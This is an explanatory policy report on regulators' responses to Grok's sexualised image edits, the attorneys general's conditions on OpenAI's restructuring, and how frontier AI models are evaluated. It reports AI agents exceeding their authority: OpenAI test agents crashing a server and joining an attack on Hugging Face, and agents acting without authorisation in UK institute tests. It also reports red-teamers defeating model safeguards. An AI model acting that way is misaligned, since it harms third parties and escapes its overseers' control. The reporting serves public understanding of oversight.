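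In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users soon began using it to undress women and children in pictures. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

That figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued in 2023 over earlier research. The group examined a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted in eleven days. It judged that about 100 of them sexualised someone who looked like a child, and applied that rate to the full total. With so few cases in the sample, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 18,000, which is more than 1,600 a day, and 28,000. The group didn't establish whether each picture showed a real child.

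### Two weeks in January

On 2 January 2026 India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images. The same day, French ministers referred the images to prosecutors in Paris, who were already investigating X's algorithms. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X a formal notice on 3 January. That day Musk put the blame on users and left the tool as it was, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

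Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026). Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of famous women and minors. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year.

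X made its first change on 9 January, limiting picture requests in public replies to paying subscribers. Reporters found almost immediately that anyone could still edit pictures for free with the new button or in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office complained that X had merely turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January. Malaysia's regulator did the same on 11 January, complaining that X's replies to its notices relied mainly on users to report harmful images. Neither country blocked X itself. Indian officials said X had "accepted its mistake" and promised better safeguards, according to BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one on 14 January.

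Later on 14 January, X announced a second change, under which Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. X would also stop users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, each after X had told it about the new safeguards.

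The second change worked fairly well on Grok's public account and badly elsewhere. Within two days, Guardian reporters used the separate app to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could post the results on X. In a larger Reuters test, nine reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another, and Grok still produced sexualised pictures when they said that the subject had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeats this finding.

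In mid-January the Reuters reporters got sexualised pictures from 45 of 55 requests (82%), and at the end of the month from 29 of 43 (67%). With samples this small, chance could plausibly explain the drop. Reuters also tried the same requests on three rival chatbots, and all three refused.

### What each authority could do

| Authority | Main steps in 2026 | Law | Most it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
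| India's technology ministry | 72-hour notice, 2 January | Information Technology Act | End X's immunity for what users post |
| Paris prosecutors | Took up the images from 2 January; searched X's office, 3 February | Criminal law | Prosecute the company and its managers |
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Rules for online services | Block a service without going to court |
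| Malaysia's communications regulator | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act | Restrict access |
| Ofcom | Investigation, 12 January | Online Safety Act | Fine of £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue; ask a court to block X |
| California's attorney general | Investigation, 14 January; demand to stop, 16 January | State laws on unfair competition and deepfake pornography | Seek an injunction and $2,500 or more per violation |
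| 35 US attorneys general | Joint letter, 23 January | Their own states' laws | Sue separately |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | Digital Services Act (DSA) | Fine of 6% of worldwide turnover; urgent interim orders |
| ICO | Investigation, 3 February | UK data protection law | Fine of £17.5m or 4% of turnover; order to stop using the data |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Inquiry, 17 February | GDPR | Fine of €20m or 4% of turnover; order to stop using the data |

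A fine of ten per cent of annual revenue is large, about five weeks' worth, but a company pays it only after an investigation that can last years. Indonesia was able to block Grok without first proving a breach in court.

Ofcom can also have a service cut off, but only if a court agrees and the breach is continuing. It can ask for an interim order before finishing its investigation. But this takes nearly as much evidence as a full order, as Griffiths (2026) explained in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom itself order a company to act in an emergency, within limits.

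The slowness has a purpose, because blocking Grok also stops people from using it to check a fact or draft a letter, and a ministry that can block a chatbot overnight can do the same to a newspaper. Indonesia's ministry used its power against an obvious harm and lifted the block after three weeks, but a court would be a better safeguard than relying on the ministry to use that power well.

### Whether the threats caused the changes

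By the second week of January, some authority was acting almost every day, so any change X made would have come soon after a threat. X made its first change on the day of Ofcom's deadline and its second within hours of Bonta's announcement, but those dates also fit several other explanations. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have hurt the company far more than losing Grok's users in Indonesia. Apple and Google kept the apps, but X couldn't be sure that they would. X also had to worry about advertisers and many angry users.

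The content of the changes is better evidence of why X made them than the dates are. An advertiser would presumably want the pictures gone everywhere, but X applied part of the second change only where the pictures were illegal, which makes most sense if it was worried about the law in particular countries. The other part applied to Grok's account worldwide, and commercial pressure could explain that just as well. There was also something close to an exchange with Malaysia and Indonesia, which restored access once X had given them assurances.

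The joint letter from the attorneys general and the formal inquiries by the Commission, the ICO and the Irish regulator all came after 14 January, so they can't have caused either change, except to the extent that X anticipated them.

The clearest case of a regulator changing the product came later and concerned age checks on X, not Grok's pictures of real people. During its investigation, Ofcom found that accounts that had not proved their age could sometimes still see pornography. It told the company, which fixed the fault immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The fault was specific and probably cheap to repair, and there is no sign that senators or advertisers were pressing X about it.

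### The inquiries after January

Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. In February it announced an audit in which its researchers would use X and Grok from Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and set aside the duties to protect children from pornography without deciding whether X had broken them. Nine months after opening the case, it had not reached even a provisional finding on the remaining issues.

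The law also limited what Ofcom could investigate. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through search. Ofcom could investigate the spread of Grok's images on X, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, where the Guardian's reporters had found the safeguards weakest.

The overlap in several bodies' powers helped in this case. The ICO is investigating whether xAI, as well as X, used people's data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. These questions apply whether or not anyone shared the images.

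The European Commission's case rests on a duty that X had before the scandal. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission examines whether X did this for Grok. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

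A missing assessment ought to be easier to prove than most breaches, but the Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. X could argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle disagrees, because Grok is either part of X or a related system, and wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their assessments.

DSA cases are generally slow. On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings about scam advertisements, in proceedings the Commission had opened in April 2024. The Commission approved a compliance plan from X in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), but the plan appears to concern an older case, in which it fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification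 badges and poor transparency.

The French investigation carries the most personal risk for Musk. Prosecutors summoned him to a voluntary interview, and Le Monde reported in March that they suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. X has denied wrongdoing and called the search of its office politically motivated.

### Censorship and selective enforcement

Musk said the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". He also complained that it was targeting X when other AI tools could make similar pictures.

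The complaint about censorship has little force against a ban on sexual images of children, which are illegal almost everywhere. It has more force against remedies such as blocking a site, which Ofcom acknowledged could affect freedom of expression. Ofcom judges whether platforms' systems are adequate, and said it does not tell them which posts to remove. This leaves X more freedom than a list of forbidden posts would, though a cautious company may still remove lawful pictures.

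The charge of selective enforcement had some merit. People had been using other chatbots to put women in bikinis before January, and websites built for undressing people had existed for years. But Ofcom had by then investigated more than 90 platforms and fined an AI nudification site for weak age checks. Grok also differed from its rivals in ways a regulator could reasonably care about. The rivals refused the requests Reuters tried, and none of them published images underneath the victim's own posts.

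European regulators also faced political pressure in the other direction, from a US administration that wanted them to enforce the DSA less. If the European Commission moved slowly against X, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was being careful about its evidence or about Washington's reaction.

### The EU ban on "nudifier" tools

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend the AI Act contained no ban on such tools. After the Grok episode, member states began to ask for one. Ireland supported adding it to the bill, if the drafters took care to avoid unintended consequences, in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected by early March. The Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March, and both positions included a ban. The Belgian minister responsible for digital policy had backed what was called the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times'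 *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The name and the dates make it very likely that Grok caused the ban. The scandal also came at a convenient time, because legislators were already working on a bill they had to finish by August. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal. Governments gave up almost nothing under it, whereas the ban on biometric identification that the EU's data protection authorities wanted in 2021 would have restricted governments' own police.

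The law prohibits supplying or using AI to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out two ways in which a provider can break it. One is to design a system for the purpose. The other has two parts:

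- Making the images is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse when somebody reports it.

The second route matters for general chatbots such as Grok, which nobody sells as an undressing tool. In January anyone could get the pictures from Grok with a short request, so it would easily have met the first condition. Any dispute would have been about its safeguards, and a test like Reuters's would be good evidence. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

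It is less clear whether the ban covers the typical picture of January 2026, an altered photograph of a woman in a bikini. Because a bikini covers the intimate parts, a court could decide that such a picture is humiliating but outside the ban. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

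Some campaigners who wanted action against these tools still criticised the ban. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, since the AI Act already provides for regular reviews of its list of banned practices. A review would probably have produced better drafting, but much later. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when the Commission had yet to enforce the DSA against X. The ban reaches further than the DSA's strictest duties, though, because it covers separate apps and small websites as well as the largest platforms.

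Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, notes that national market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the ban, though Grok will probably fall within the AI Office's extended remit. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

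### British law after Grok

Sharing an intimate image without consent, including one made with AI, was already a crime in Britain. Parliament had also voted in 2025 to make it a crime to create such an image or ask for one, but ministers had not brought the offence into force. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, they announced that they would do so, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

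The speed was possible because the law was already written. Britain's ban on nudification tools was also already planned, as ministers had announced it in December 2025. Grok had more influence on the plan to regulate chatbots. In February, two weeks after Ofcom described how the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content did not cover all chatbots, the prime minister promised to extend those duties to all of them.

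*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that new British and American rules require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, whereas the EU sets no fixed deadline. The American rule comes from an act of May 2025, so Grok did not prompt it. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

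### Sites with no market to lose

X was unusually easy for regulators to pressure, whereas most sexual deepfakes come from much more obscure sources. X had users in every country that objected, and the harm was public, so regulators could learn about it without a leak or an inspection. They could also call the worst images illegal without first settling a difficult legal question.

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The count is broad, since only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online, while 22 had pages that showed their name and portrait next to a link to an undressing tool. Most of the harm was on small sites, often based offshore, which the DSA's strictest duties don't cover.

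These sites are more like Clearview than X, and Griffiths told the Lords committee that fines against them are hard to collect. A site can also block British visitors to escape a court order and unblock them later, so Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek an order against a site just for failing to pay a fine. The European Commission has turned to the companies that bring such tools customers, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the tools from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

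## OpenAI's restructuring and the consent of two attorneys general

OpenAI could not ignore two state attorneys general when it wanted to change its corporate form in 2025, because either could have gone to court to stop it. They were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters.

### Why a charity has to satisfy an attorney general

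OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or vaguely defined to sue when its directors misuse its assets, so American states mostly leave such suits to the attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone alive. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even if the charity was formed elsewhere.

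Each attorney general had something close to a veto over the restructuring, though not a formal one. OpenAI needed both of them to promise not to object, because investors don't want shares in a company whose new structure a judge might later undo.

### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreement

In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was to receive any profits above a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in the new corporation and pay for work in health care, education and science.

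OpenAI had a reasonable case for restructuring. It was competing with for-profit companies that could raise capital on ordinary terms, and a charity with tens of billions of dollars can do a lot of good. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, had said the nonprofit would receive full value for its stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024).

Lawyers, nonprofits and former employees replied in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. On that view, a charity that sells its control over AGI may be giving up its purpose, even at a good price.

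On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI mentioned talks with both offices in its announcement. OpenAI was also under pressure from Elon Musk, a co-founder, who was suing to block the restructuring and had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover, so OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to want some nonprofit control.

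On 5 September, after reports linking chatbots to suicides, Jennings and Bonta used their review of OpenAI's restructuring to raise ChatGPT's safety for young people with the company's board. Dozens of attorneys general had just written to AI companies about chatbots and children, but these two also had a transaction to approve. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) notes that their letter reminded the board that the restructuring was "subject to review". Less than three weeks later, Bonta said he was encouraged by what OpenAI had done, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The lawsuit by bereaved parents probably mattered at least as much as the attorneys general's review.

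OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

### The conditions

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions in the two documents. The table lists the main ones and what outsiders knew about each by autumn 2026. "The company" means the new public benefit corporation.

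| Condition | Where it came from | Record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | OpenAI promised nonprofit control in May 2025, under pressure | In place |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Absent from the 2024 plan; narrower than the old rule, which put the mission first in everything | In the company's charter; critics question the practice |
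| Nonprofit's safety committee can require precautions, including halting a release | The committee already had this power | Chair says it formally requested two delays |
| A second director, besides the committee's chair, serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Agreement | Appointed in September 2026 |
| 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for itself | Agreement | No known use |
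| Regular meetings with the attorney general's office | Agreement | Not public |
| Yearly public report on progress towards the mission | Agreement; Delaware law requires none | None by September |

The California Department of Justice's (2025) agreement with OpenAI sends disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It sets no penalties, and its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so a user or former employee would have trouble enforcing it. If OpenAI gives notice of a major change, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but would still have to go to court to block the change.

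Neither attorney general can order OpenAI to hold back a model. Attorneys general supervise nonprofits, not public benefit corporations, so to intervene, Bonta or Jennings would have to show that OpenAI had broken a specific term or that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duties. The most important conditions are also less precise, which makes them much harder to enforce. A judge can easily count directors, but would need good evidence of their reasons to decide whether they considered "only the mission" when approving a model.

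### What the officials added

The nonprofit did far better than it would have under the 2024 plan, but it has less than it had before the restructuring. It no longer manages the ordinary business, and it lost its right to all profits above the cap and its exclusive right to govern AGI.

The best-known condition preserved the safety committee's existing authority to halt releases, which the California agreement describes as one that it "has and will continue to have". The agreement traces the committee's wider role to a board decision of September 2024. But the 2024 restructuring plan made no provision for the nonprofit to oversee safety, so keeping the committee at the nonprofit was a gain. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

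The attorneys general's effect on the value of the nonprofit's stake is harder to establish. Press reports in January 2025 put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of OpenAI, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit ended up with 26%, worth $130 billion. OpenAI's value had by then risen to about $500 billion, so the original stake would have been worth between $45 billion and $95 billion, and the rest of the increase came from the larger percentage. Delaware hired a financial adviser to check the terms, but Musk's group had also bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February, which made $30 billion very hard to defend.

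### The first year

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but complained that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee acted. The committee had the same authority before the agreement, so the delays don't show that the attorneys general changed anything.

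The break-in at Hugging Face that July was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

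The agreement covers safety decisions like these, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it had its own staff. Its power to halt a release would not have helped much, because the models were still being tested. Its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models could have helped, but only if the committee had known about the problem.

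OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring, and has asked the committee to oversee its investigation. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. This met the requirement for a second such director about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

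Both attorneys general then turned to their ordinary powers. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and Jennings's office had served its own subpoena by early November (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which California can use against any company, whether or not it is a charity.

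Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by every defendant, the penalty would total only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

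The suit also suggests that the agreement gave Bonta less information than he needed. OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and "timely information about its operations", but he now accuses the company of withholding details of the incidents. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

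### Whether the officials conceded too much

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, thought the attorneys general should have rejected the plan. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The company's structure partly supports his view, since shareholders with a two-thirds majority can dismiss up to a third of its directors in any twelve months, and directors who put the mission first could lose their seats. Not For Private Gain was less critical, calling the result a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but still contrary to the charity's purpose.

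In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta replied that his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and put safety first. Jennings said the agreement let OpenAI remain a global innovator while strengthening its guardrails, and that her office was "not shy" about going to court.

The attorneys general also had good reason to settle. A lawsuit could have lasted years, and a judge might have accepted that a richer nonprofit served the mission well enough. If they had lost, OpenAI could have carried out something closer to its original plan, without the conditions.

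But Bonta also had an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. The agreement's opening pages praise the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to California, and its first condition requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state. The state's economy is a proper concern for an elected official, but it has little to do with protecting a charity meant to benefit all of humanity.

### A power that depended on OpenAI's timetable

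OpenAI had to satisfy both Bonta and Jennings, who were asking much the same legal question, whether the charity's assets and purpose would be safe. OpenAI was also in a hurry because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had promised up to $40 billion in the spring of 2025 but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year.

Suppose one official had a 20% chance of delaying the deal past the deadline. OpenAI's expected loss of funding would then be 0.2 × $20 billion, or $4 billion. If a second official had an independent 20% chance, the chance of missing the deadline would rise to 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and the expected loss to $7.2 billion. The officials worked together, so the second probably added less than this. OpenAI would also have kept the shares it meant to sell, so the loss of funding overstates the damage. Even so, modest safety conditions cost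 OpenAI little compared with the risk of delay.

The attorneys general largely lost this advantage once they agreed not to object. They can still sue, but OpenAI no longer needs their agreement to receive the money. OpenAI's next large transaction may be a sale of shares to the public, for which it filed confidentially in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). It would have to give California 21 days' notice only if the sale involved one of the listed changes, such as a change of control or weaker rights for the nonprofit, so it might not have to give any.

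Few other frontier developers could face a review like this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that was never a charity, and Google and Meta are ordinary companies. Even at OpenAI, the two attorneys general had this influence over a change in the company's ownership and control, not over its models. OpenAI did not need either official's consent to restart its largest training run on 28 August 2026, two days after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack.

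## Government institutes and outside evaluators of frontier AI models

Since 2023, governments and charities have set up several organisations that can test whether a developer's next AI model is dangerous. They try to find out, for example, how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, how well it can break into computers, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test. Most need the developer's permission to examine a model, and very few have the power to act on what they find.

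### Who examines the models, and on whose terms

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 with an initial £100 million. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. But it has no statutory mandate, and, as Schwab and colleagues point out, it tests the models that companies choose to submit.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. CAISI doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it tested in 2025.

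Private evaluators work under contract. METR, the nonprofit that the FTC is investigating, is funded by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. Irregular, a business that tests how well models can hack, has developers among its customers. The contract can limit what the evaluator publishes. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed in its report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication.

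Other groups grade companies without testing their models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gives each company a percentage for how well it manages risk. Both rely mainly on published documents, so they can grade a company without its cooperation, but the documents may make its practices look much better or worse than they are.

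| Examiner | Who grants access | Who pays | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer, by agreement | UK taxpayers | It tells the developer and may publish |
| CAISI | Developer, by agreement; nobody if the model is downloadable | US taxpayers | It tells the developer; other officials may act under other laws |
| EU AI Office | Developer, under legal compulsion since August 2026 | EU budget | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines |
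| Private evaluators | Developer, by contract | Donors or developers | Developer decides |
| Company graders | Nobody, for public documents | Mostly donors | Bad publicity |

The government institutes are independent of developers but not of ministers. The British government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, and wants both companies to invest in Britain. Ministers might therefore prefer Britain's institute to keep an embarrassing result private.

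Evaluators can also cause harm. In July 2026, the UK institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

### Twenty jurisdictions with many tests and little authority

In June and July 2026, Schwab's team read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China because they wanted to study places that must govern models built elsewhere. They recorded every rule they found on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing, and had outside experts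 check the results for each jurisdiction.

Of the 382 provisions they found, only 85 (22%) were binding. The EU and Brazil together had more than half of these, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had none. Of the 136 provisions on testing, only six were binding, and just two of those required the company that built a model to test it. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's. Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment, while thirty allowed for assessment by an independent third party.

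Only nine of the 144 bodies in the study are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those nine, including the UK institute, have no enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

Most of the rules also call for safety tests or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) without specifying which results would be unacceptable. Without an agreed standard, an evaluator can describe a model's abilities, but the developer can always reply that nobody had said those abilities were too dangerous.

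Schwab and colleagues studied what the documents require, not what companies do, so the 22% figure does not measure how much pressure developers feel. They found no binding rules in Japan, but a Japanese expert told them that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study also based its categories partly on the AI Act, which partly explains why the EU looks so complete. Jurisdictions without a frontier developer have less reason to write rules for one, although the EU shows that a jurisdiction with a large market can do so anyway.

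### What developers changed when evaluators agreed

In July 2025, FLI and SaferAI both concluded that developers' plans for severe risks were weak. SaferAI gave no company more than 35%, and FLI's highest overall grade was a C+. In both July and December, no company scored above a D in FLI's existential safety category, which covers preparation for AI that people might fail to control.

The two groups read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. FLI also campaigns against building superintelligent AI, so its critics can reasonably suspect it of grading harshly. But readers can easily check whether a company has published a plan, and FLI's main complaint was that no company had a credible one.

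Companies did publish more. Meta and xAI released their first safety frameworks in February 2025. Both had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to have frameworks ready by then, so the deadline explains the date better than the grades do. xAI's framework was a draft, and the final version came out in August 2025, three months later than promised and a few weeks after xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for model developers.

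Companies both strengthened and weakened their plans. Google DeepMind added the risk of harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors would carry on if it stopped. It promised regular public reports on risk instead. Anthropic's reasoning is hard to dismiss, but the graders had wanted more commitments like the one it dropped.

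Evaluators had more success when they complained about time and access. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had previously taken months. METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. In August, Time reported that Google had given the UK institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. These complaints came from people with direct experience of different companies, so they are less likely to rest on the same mistake.

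By then OpenAI had already given METR more information about GPT-5, including the model's written reasoning and answers to questions about its training. Google gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3 that November and published a report on the model's dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access. The evaluators could not have required any of this, and each company can offer less next time. The criticism probably helped, because refusing access looks bad and granting it takes fairly little effort.

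Developers responded fastest to specific faults. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned some of its safeguards after testers from the two government institutes found a general way around them. In December 2025 the UK institute reported that its experts had defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

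In these cases the developer and the evaluator wanted the same thing, since developers don't gain from security flaws in their own products. The demand for a credible plan before building more powerful AI is different, because meeting it could require developers to stop. Developers can correctly reply that a detailed plan for controlling a system nobody has built would be mostly guesswork, but that could also be a reason to build such systems more slowly.

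### The argument for keeping access voluntary

The James Madison Institute opposes a compulsory checkpoint before models are released. The think tank fears that any administration that inherited one would use it as a political tool. It instead endorses a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would agree to share any model with significant new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to spot threats and respond through existing channels, without a new law.

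Voluntary access may also produce better information. A company that trusts its testers can show them unfinished safeguards, versions of a model without safeguards, and problems nobody has asked about. In 2025 Anthropic gave the government institutes prototype safeguards to attack, which no regulator would have known to demand. Once a regulator can fine the company, its lawyers are likely to answer only what the regulator asks. India has applied similar reasoning to incident reports. Schwab and colleagues note that its guidelines attach no penalty to its planned national database, so that companies will report more.

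Voluntary access works best with the companies that least need oversight. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers have not signed it. A developer can also withdraw access after an unwelcome report. An evaluator that knows this may soften its next report, perhaps without noticing.

A government could combine the two approaches by keeping an institute that companies trust and giving enforcement powers to a separate regulator. The difficulty is deciding whether the institute should report serious findings to the regulator. If it always does, companies may become as guarded with the institute as they are with the regulator, but if it never does, the regulator may learn about a danger too late. The institute could sensibly keep ordinary findings confidential and report only those above a threshold set in advance,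 but that would again require a pass mark.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

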